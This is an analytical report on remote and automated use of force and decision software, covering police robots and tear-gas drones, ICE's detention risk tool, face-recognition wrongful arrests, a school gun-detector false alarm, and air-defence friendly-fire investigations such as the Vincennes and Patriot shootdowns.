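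Gas spreads to whoever is nearby, so aiming matters less than it does with a bullet. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by the civil liberties network INCLO and the medical charity Physicians for Human Rights, cites a United Nations inquiry which found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. It also cites a foreign correspondent who saw a drone use gas on a communal tent about 500 metres inside Gaza, where women and children were taking no part in the protest. Israeli police began using the drones against Israeli citizens in 2022, at a protest by Bedouin in the Negev desert.

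In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used a drone to drop tear gas on farmers who were trying to march to Delhi and were still across the state line in Punjab. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reports that a Punjab official wrote to his Haryana counterpart to ask that the drone stay out of Punjab. An Indian security official quoted in a news report on ttef.in said that these drones fire their shells on the operator's commands. The operator could use force in Punjab, where another state's police were responsible for order, without leaving Haryana.

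### Gun turrets in Hebron and Korea

In 2022 the Israeli army mounted a remote-controlled turret above a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. The turret can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, but the army said it would fire only the bullets during the trial, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. Sponge-tipped bullets don't usually kill, but they have caused serious injuries. The army put two more robotic guns on a tower overlooking the Al-Aroub refugee camp.

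*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that these guns use artificial intelligence to track targets. If the software only follows someone a soldier has picked out, the soldier still chooses the target, as with the tracking drone. But the software may greatly affect whether the shot hits, and soldiers may use a gun more often if it reliably hits moving people from a distance. In this respect the guns resemble the drone that Axon proposed.

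Samsung developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, in the 2000s to help guard South Korea's border with North Korea. Its cameras detect anyone who approaches, and it can demand a password. Sources disagree about whether it can fire without an operator. Some accounts describe an automatic mode that would allow this, but the manufacturer has said that the gun can't fire automatically, and VOA Learning English lists South Korea's border guns among remote-controlled weapons.

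The disagreement may come partly from asking about different things. A gun could have an automatic mode that soldiers never switch on, or engineers could have built the mode into a prototype and left it out of later versions. Such a mode would be fairly easy to design for the zone between the two Koreas, because hardly anyone has permission to walk through it and the target profile could therefore be almost any human shape. However, a gun with that profile would not distinguish a North Korean soldier on a raid from one trying to defect.

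### Who aimed and who fired

The table shows who seems to have performed the main steps with each machine.

| Machine | Who chose the target | Who aimed | Who fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot, 2016 | Police | Police, by driving the robot | Police |
| San Francisco robots, 2022 (never used this way) | Police | Police | Police |
| Axon's Taser drone, 2022 (proposal) | Remote operator | Remote operator, with help from software | Remote operator |
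| School drones, 2026 (no real attack yet) | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot |
| Tear-gas drones, Gaza and India | Operator, usually an area or a crowd | Operator | Operator |
| Hebron turret, 2022 | Apparently a soldier | Software tracks the target | Soldier |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Disputed | Software, at least in part | Disputed |

People control nearly all of these machines remotely. Police and soldiers can now use force from further away and at less risk to themselves, but these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a machine makes the choice. The Dallas and San Francisco cases are not evidence that machines are starting to decide whom to kill.

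The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. Most public information about who aimed and fired comes from the police forces, armies and companies involved, which have an interest in saying that a human was in charge. Someone watching a turret from the street could not tell whether a soldier or a program had turned it. This hardly matters for Dallas, because the robot had no means of choosing a target, but it matters more for the turrets, because software already performs some of the operator's tasks.

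### Whether distance helps officers hold fire

Police and their suppliers argue that distance makes force less violent, because an officer watching a screen in another room can wait, while one facing an armed man may shoot out of fear. Axon applied this argument in its rules for drones, which require operators who are not in immediate danger to de-escalate whenever possible. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned weapons on robots, with no exception for police. He gave the example of a robot that uses less-lethal force to drive an armed suspect out of a building (Police Magazine, 2024). Israel likewise says that its West Bank turrets save both Israeli and Palestinian lives.

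In June 2026, a suspect with a knife was hiding in a house in Sacramento County, California, and did not respond to negotiators. *Robot Police Officers* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying that an officer flew in a drone with a strong magnet and pulled the knife out of the suspect's hand. A deputy who had gone in on foot might well have fired.

But distance also removes a reason not to use force, because no one has to go there. Before the Gaza protests, a Border Police commander, Yaakov Shabtai, said that the tear-gas drone removed any danger to the troops and could reach places "that until now we couldn't get to" (Winer, 2018, *Israel to Deploy Tear Gas Drones Against Gaza Border Protests*). Shabtai meant both points as praise, but the second suggests that people will face force in places where they would otherwise have faced none, as when gas fell on a tent 500 metres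 beyond the fence.

A lot therefore depends on whether the machine replaces more dangerous force or adds to the total. In Sacramento it probably replaced something worse, and in Dallas it may have saved other officers from harm, though it killed Johnson. At the Gaza fence it seems to have at least partly added to the total. None of these cases has a proper comparison, such as similar stand-offs with and without a robot, so the police argument is plausible but untested.

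The argument also works better for a barricaded man than for a school shooting. A pilot in Austin is in no danger, and so has no reason to be afraid or to fire in self-defence. But in a school shooting the pilot still has to decide quickly, because children may be dying, and the system exists to get a drone to the attacker in seconds.

### Joh's case for regulating first

In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues for setting rules on armed police robots before police use them widely. She begins with Dallas but accepts that the robot there was remote-controlled and improvised. She is concerned with what police might use next, since departments already owned hundreds of robots, mostly for bomb disposal, and equipment that armies develop often ends up with the police.

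Joh's main example of what can go wrong is the body camera. Only a handful of American police departments used body cameras before 2014, when an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown. Many then bought them quickly, often without detailed rules about who could see the recordings. Seattle posted all the footage from its trial on YouTube, while other departments released nothing without a court order. Joh calls this "use first, regulate later", and expects more serious consequences if police do the same with machines that can hurt people.

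Joh also argues that the existing limits are weaker than they look. In 2016 the Pentagon said it would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and a vice president of iRobot, which was working with Taser's maker, ruled out a robot that used force on its own. Both were policy choices that either organisation could reverse without developing new technology. Joh therefore favours a ban on police robots that can decide to use force without human input, at least until there are rules on control, security and accountability. But she doubts that keeping a human in the loop is enough, because an officer who can't tell how the software reached its conclusion may have little basis for rejecting it.

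Some of Joh's questions apply to remote control too. American courts give officers considerable leeway because officers often have to decide in seconds while afraid for their lives. In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, Joh asks what reasonable lethal force would look like when the police are far from the person who poses the threat. If distance lets officers hold fire, as police say, it seems fair to expect more restraint from them when they use a robot.

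San Francisco's experience mostly supports Joh's case for early rules. Because California required approval in advance, residents could argue about lethal robots before the city's police had used one, and they changed the outcome. In Dallas, the discussion started only after Johnson's death. Early rules do require lawmakers to guess what the machines will be like, and they may formally permit something nobody was doing, which is how San Francisco's first vote looked to its opponents.

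Joh wanted uniform national rules. She proposed a federal commission on robotics and suggested that the federal government attach conditions to the money it gives police departments. That has not happened on any scale. EFF argued in 2026 that whether American police arm their drones still depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on law, and that those commitments can weaken. Its example was Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, whose chief executive had said it was misguided for the company to stop the military from arming its drones.

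Congress has begun to consider federal money for armed drones for schools rather than the police. Blad reports that in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee said the Justice Department should let schools spend some safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems". That wording restricts where the drones come from and how much harm they may do, but not who aims or fires them.

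## Software that leads to arrest or detention

Police and immigration officers also use decision-support systems, which produce a risk score, a name or an alert but do not control weapons. A human is formally involved in each decision, and lawsuits have left fairly detailed records of what these people did with the output.

### How ICE scored the people it arrested

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport. The law requires it to detain some of them, but it may release others until an immigration court hears their case, if they satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will turn up for hearings. Since 2013, officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whom to release. *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws*, from the American Immigration Council,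 explains that officers enter database records and interview answers, and the program rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, then recommends whether to detain the person.

The program could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. After that, the program could rate someone as low risk on both measures but could not recommend release.

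ICE also seems to have made low ratings harder to get. The program adds up points, and a total of 10 puts a person in the high-risk category. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), lawyers for the detainees, write in their brief *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* that people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 used to get 14 points for how they entered. Those who had entered earlier got none, and those with an unknown entry date got one. The June 2017 version apparently gave all of them 14, enough for a high-risk rating before the program counted anything else.

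### Low-risk detainees in New York

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action filed in 2020, detainees accused ICE's New York office of refusing to release almost anyone. Their main evidence was ICE data that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a separate lawsuit. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed what happened to people the program had rated low on both danger and flight risk. Judge Hellerstein set out the figures in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

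| Outcome for low-risk people | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

If the scoring did become stricter, people who still got low ratings after June 2017 should have been safer on average than those who got them before. Officers would then have had more reason to release them, which would make the fall in releases harder to justify.

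ICE denied having a no-release policy. It said that most of the people it arrested in New York had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in the 2019 fiscal year), and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. Hellerstein answered that ICE had not claimed that either number changed sharply in 2017, so neither could explain a sudden drop in releases. He found that the detainees would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had before 6 June 2017.

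### The officer, the software or the rule

ICE maintained that its officers made the decisions. A spokesman, quoted in a court filing in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, confirmed that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation but said that staff could override the program. That was formally correct, but an ICE official testified in November 2020 that New York officers still took the program's recommendation into account, months after the judge's order. Hausman points out in *Risk Assessment as Policy* that these officers lack the prestige and independence of judges, who use similar tools to decide on bail. They may therefore find it harder to depart from their agency's recommendations.

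The June 2017 email telling field offices about the rule change said all the software's recommendations would "now be compliant" with President Trump's executive orders on immigration enforcement. An ICE memo that February had already told officers to grant release "sparingly". Because the software and the officers' instructions both shifted against release at about the same time, the New York figures can't show how much of the fall came from each.

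Events after the lawsuit suggest that the software was not essential to the high rate of detention. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) ended the case without any admission by ICE. It required the New York office to tell officers that release and bond were always available in these cases, and that the program "is not the final decisionmaker". Yet Newsday reports that from March 2022 to February 2025 the office released only 0.8 per cent of the people covered by the settlement and set bond for 0.4 per cent. These figures are not limited to people with low ratings, but before June 2017 the office had released people or set bond in about 29 per cent of all cases.

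In August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaking the settlement and ordered it to agree on a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the court will monitor ICE for one extra day for each day it fails to comply. ICE did not respond to Newsday's request for comment.

Officers also influenced the software. *The Human Factor*, a study of the program, compared how often officers disagreed with its low-risk ratings and with its high-risk ratings. Where the gap between those two rates was larger, later versions of the program scored people more harshly. The decision to detain is probably best attributed to ICE's leadership, which set a policy of detention that both the program and the officers then applied. Officers could still refuse to sign a detention order, but they had little encouragement to do so.

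### From a face match to handcuffs

Face recognition software can lead police to suspect someone who has no connection to the crime, whereas officers in the ICE cases knew whom they were holding.

Robert Williams, who lives near Detroit, became a suspect after a shop's security camera filmed a man stealing watches in 2018. Software compared an image from the video with stored photographs and returned Williams's driver's licence photo as a possible match. Police showed a line-up that included his photo to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. A detective applied for a warrant, a magistrate approved it, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who was not the thief.

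The detective, the person shown the line-up and the magistrate could each have stopped the arrest, but each relied on the step before. The line-up looked like a second piece of evidence but mostly repeated the first. The software had found someone who looked like the man in the video, so it's not surprising that a person who had seen only the same video picked him too. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term doesn't fit the detective well, since the detective could have looked for other evidence, but the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

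Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main changes to police practice:

- Police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.
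- They may not hold a line-up after a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition in a case. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The police department replied that officers had only general policies to guide them when they arrested Williams, and that it had since written a specific policy with three independent sign-offs.

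The second rule seems the most important, because it requires police to find other evidence before a witness sees the photo. But a written policy may not be enough. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, police policy already treated a face match as only a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge said the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge let the suit against the detective go ahead, but has not decided whether the detective is liable.

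### How many wrongful arrests

*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (CBS News, June 2026) reported "over a dozen" known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail sued police in North Dakota, alleging that they had treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). North Dakota's 2025 limits on police robots would not have helped her, because they apply only to weapons. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes similar mistakes in Florida.

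The true number is probably higher. A defendant who never learns that police used face recognition can't challenge the match, and someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never sue.

Court files also can't show how often the technology prevents a mistake. A correct match might lead police to the real thief and spare someone an eyewitness had wrongly picked out, but that person would have no reason to sue and might never know. Detroit's audit will miss most such cases too, since it covers only those in which police used a match to get a warrant. A dozen or so wrongful arrests show that police can misuse a match, but not whether they arrest more innocent people with the software than without it.

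### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice. The county's schools use software made by Omnilert to look for guns in video from more than 7,000 security cameras. The software flagged Allen's Doritos bag as a possible gun.

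Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a school safety official with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
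| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that police pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him, finding the crisp packet.

The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. But school staff also receive the alerts "for awareness", and Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation. The cancellation stopped the official route to the police but not the principal's phone call. By the time the message reached the officers, it described a person with a weapon rather than a possible gun awaiting review. The system, including its human review, had worked as designed until someone outside that review acted on the same alert.

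Omnilert expressed regret and blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The company and the school district said the technology had worked. The police defended their officers, who had responded to the report they received. The district said it would remind staff of the procedure in annual safety training. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

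### Why most alarms would be false

When very few of the people a detector scans are armed, most of its alarms can be false even if it classifies almost everyone correctly. The numbers below are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements of Omnilert.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people a day over a school year of 200 days, for a total of 20 million scans. In 10 of those scans, the person is holding a gun. The detector flags 90 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 scans of unarmed people, so it raises 9 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Only about 1 alarm in 220 is real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.99 per cent of unarmed people.

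Next, suppose that human reviewers approve all the real alarms and cancel 99 per cent of the false ones. Finally, suppose that 1 in 100 of the cancelled alarms reaches the police anyway, as one did at Kenwood.

| Stage | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| After human review | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| After review, with 1% of cancelled alarms leaking to police | 9 | 40 | 18% |

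Human review removes nearly all the false alarms here, so it is well worth having. But if even 1 per cent of cancelled alarms still reach police, they confront unarmed people twice as often, because so many alarms are cancelled.

Face searches have the same problem. If police compare one image with 10 million licence photos, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, it will produce about ten innocent candidates and at most one guilty one. An officer who hears that the software is wrong "one time in a million" could easily conclude that a matched person is almost certainly guilty. Experiments have tested how far people defer to machines.

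The benefits are much harder to estimate, because news reports and lawsuits contain little information about how many guns these detectors have found or how many attacks they have prevented. If even one of the nine real alarms stopped a shooting, a school district might reasonably accept forty mistaken police visits a year. But it would matter a great deal whether the officers knew on the way there that the alarm was probably false.

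## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Many warships and missile batteries record their own radar data, so military investigators can often find out what a crew saw before firing. After an automated air defence shoots down the wrong aircraft, they can compare the recording with the crew's memories and sometimes establish which step went wrong and when, to the second.

### From radar echo to missile launch

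An air defence system first joins radar echoes into a track, which is a numbered symbol with a position, speed and height. Software or an operator then classifies the track as an airliner, a fighter or a missile. They use clues such as the flight path and identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defenders send a radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or may be friendly with a broken transponder.

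The Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it doesn't fire until an operator authorises the attack, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is only on the loop.

John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks the mode suited Safeguard, which would have fired only in a nuclear war. The Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to classify.

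### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a network of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his report appears in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

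Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used. Its normal route led towards the ship. American commanders in the Gulf had told their ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had examined its behaviour.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's data show | What the crew said and did |
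|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects an aircraft 47 nautical miles away | Operators start to follow it |
| 06:50 | The aircraft is sending an ordinary code that any aircraft may use | An operator reports a military code and an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | It is 28 miles away | The captain, Will Rogers, gets permission to fire at 20 miles if it ignores warnings |
| 06:52 | It passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
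| After 06:53:45 | It comes within 15 miles, still climbing | An operator reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | It is still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | It is at about 13,000 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | It is 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The F-14 report probably began with a badly designed console. The operator had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the runway, but the area from which the console read transponder replies didn't move with the symbol and stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship.

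The altitude mistake is harder to explain. The operator reported a descent while his display showed a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was already convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the evidence fit. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own display. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude, and he was mostly using his to follow the gunboats.

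Aegis detected the airliner and measured its flight correctly, but people classified it, selected it and fired. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have attacked if he had relied only on the computer's data. The crew believed one another over the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias, the usual worry about such systems. *Time*'s headline, "Blaming Men, Not Machines", is fair about who decided, but it leaves out the design of the displays. Fogarty recommended investigating changes to both the transponder console and the large screens.

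Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had very little time. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the possible threat.

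Several sailors remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the hit, but the recordings show that it passed that height only about half a minute after the first missile struck, as it fell into the sea. Without the recordings, investigators might well have believed the operator's account of a descent, because three other crew members supported it.

### The British Tornado, 2003

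Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado on its way back to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the order of events late on 22 March but gives only an approximate figure for how long the Patriot crew took to decide to fire.

1. The Tornado starts its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base.
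2. Its flight path now matches the Patriot's target profile for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen shows such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sends an IFF signal and gets no reply.
4. The crew have about one minute to decide. Their rules allow them to fire in self-defence, and they launch.
5. At 23:48 GMT the missile hits the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Neither man has tried to eject.

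The British board of inquiry identified eight groups of contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The software's target profile was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send one type of IFF signal, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft used.

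The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had known more about the surrounding air traffic.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the computer would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, which could kill a crew that waits for a better classification.

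The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile, and it used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which could suggest that the Patriot fired by itself. Hawley's account implies that Patriots were in automatic mode at this stage of the war. If this one was, the crew may have been deciding whether to stop a launch rather than whether to start one. The British summary doesn't specify which.

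### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Under this arrangement, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

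The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight. Nobody had aimed it at an aircraft, but its seeker found an American F/A-18 while searching for the ballistic missile. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* records his death.

Hawley's account makes this a much clearer case of autonomous use of force than Vincennes. The software detected and classified a missile that wasn't there, selected it and fired without anyone intending to authorise an attack. The interceptor then homed in on something else. People could intervene only by aborting the engagement after launch. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a formal reprimand.

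Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits this officer better than the Detroit detective, who had time to look for other evidence. But the officer still had some control, since a better understanding of the automatic mode would probably have prevented the launch.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined how the Patriot had performed in the invasion. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

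The system and its crews wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500 sorties. If this is treated as an error rate, it is below 0.01 per cent. But the system engaged only 11 targets, nine real missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes.

The same error rate would matter much less in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the area. The second column below is an invented example.

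| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 410 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 900 |
| Expected friendly aircraft shot down, at 1 per 20,500 sorties | 2 | 0.02 |
| Friendly share of engagements | 18% | About 0.002% |

A sortie also gives the system more than one chance to make a mistake, because several batteries may each observe the same aircraft many times. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a shootdown, the expected number of friendly aircraft lost would again be two. If the errors were independent, the chance of losing none would be about 14 per cent.

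These figures are rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and because one broken transponder can leave an aircraft unidentified for a whole flight, so errors are not always independent. In the F/A-18 case, interference produced the false track, so the error wasn't a simple misclassification. But the Patriot clearly had the same problem as the school gun detectors, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

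The board described the Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq didn't launch. It recommended more operator control, better communications and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted the encrypted IFF system repaired. The system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed hard enough for a repair.

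More human control also has drawbacks. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request permission, so the change effectively took the Patriot out of the war. He says it was lucky that no more missiles came.

### How the Army came to trust the Patriot

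Hawley had expected something like the 2003 accidents. Early studies he took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because the software couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which moved too fast for a person to manage each step. After the war, the Army was very pleased with the Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode.

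In an unpublished 1992 paper on the problems of automating air defence, Hawley urged caution, without success. The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews, apparently assuming that a more automated system needs less skill. Hawley argues that it needs more, because the operator now has to notice the rare case in which the software is wrong and understand the software well enough to know how to respond.

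A general who asked for help after the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is at the controls.

Hawley claims to have predicted what kind of accidents would happen, but not when or how many. Some caution is sensible because his own account presents him as having been right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews were trained to trust the system.

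By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, and was teaching crews to question its classifications. Hawley still thought training was too short, and wrote that similar mistakes continued in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Phalanx, 1991 and 1996

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, may be a ship's last defence against a missile. In automatic mode it can search for, track and fire at a target without a further command, because a missile this close may be only seconds away.

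In February 1991 Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the American battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, had chosen to switch the ship's Phalanx gun to automatic mode during the attack. The gun wrongly selected the chaff as its target and fired. Several rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was killed.

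In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the A-6 was still within its range. As with the F/A-18, a person gave an order, and the automated weapon then hit an aircraft that the person had not intended to attack.

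Vincennes carried two Phalanx guns. On the day it shot down the airliner, one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. A gun in automatic mode is therefore not necessarily able to fire.

### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007 a 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injures 14* and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) both raised the possibility of a software fault.

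Four days after the Lohatlha accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun had fired for an eighth of a second. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatlha gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), it was one of eight guns lined up 20 metres apart, and technicians had just finished repairing it. The accident happened on the first day of the exercise that soldiers used live ammunition.

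These accounts cannot both be right. Each of the gun's two barrels fires roughly 550 rounds a minute, so the gun would fire two or three shells in an eighth of a second and take nearly half a minute to fire 500. Two or three explosive shells seem few for 24 casualties, so the minister's figure may not be exact either.

In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a board of inquiry. Semono, a South African journalist, reported that a part had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that switches between hand and motor drive. A break there could explain why the gun swung towards the soldiers beside it. ITWeb reported that the board and a separate police investigation both ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

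If these findings are correct, the accident was a malfunction, not an autonomous use of force. Nothing suggests that the gun's computer classified or selected the soldiers as targets. The "robot" headlines came before the findings, though an army spokesman quoted by MountainRunner had already assumed a mechanical problem. The word "computerised" still made it easy to imagine that the gun had chosen to fire on its crew.

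### Whether air defences have lowered the standard

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defences have already changed what armies accept as human control. They catalogued 28 systems and studied failures that brought down civilian and military aircraft, including Iran Air Flight 655, the two aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles, and airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They write that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling a weapon to supervising it, often without the time or information to judge what it was doing.

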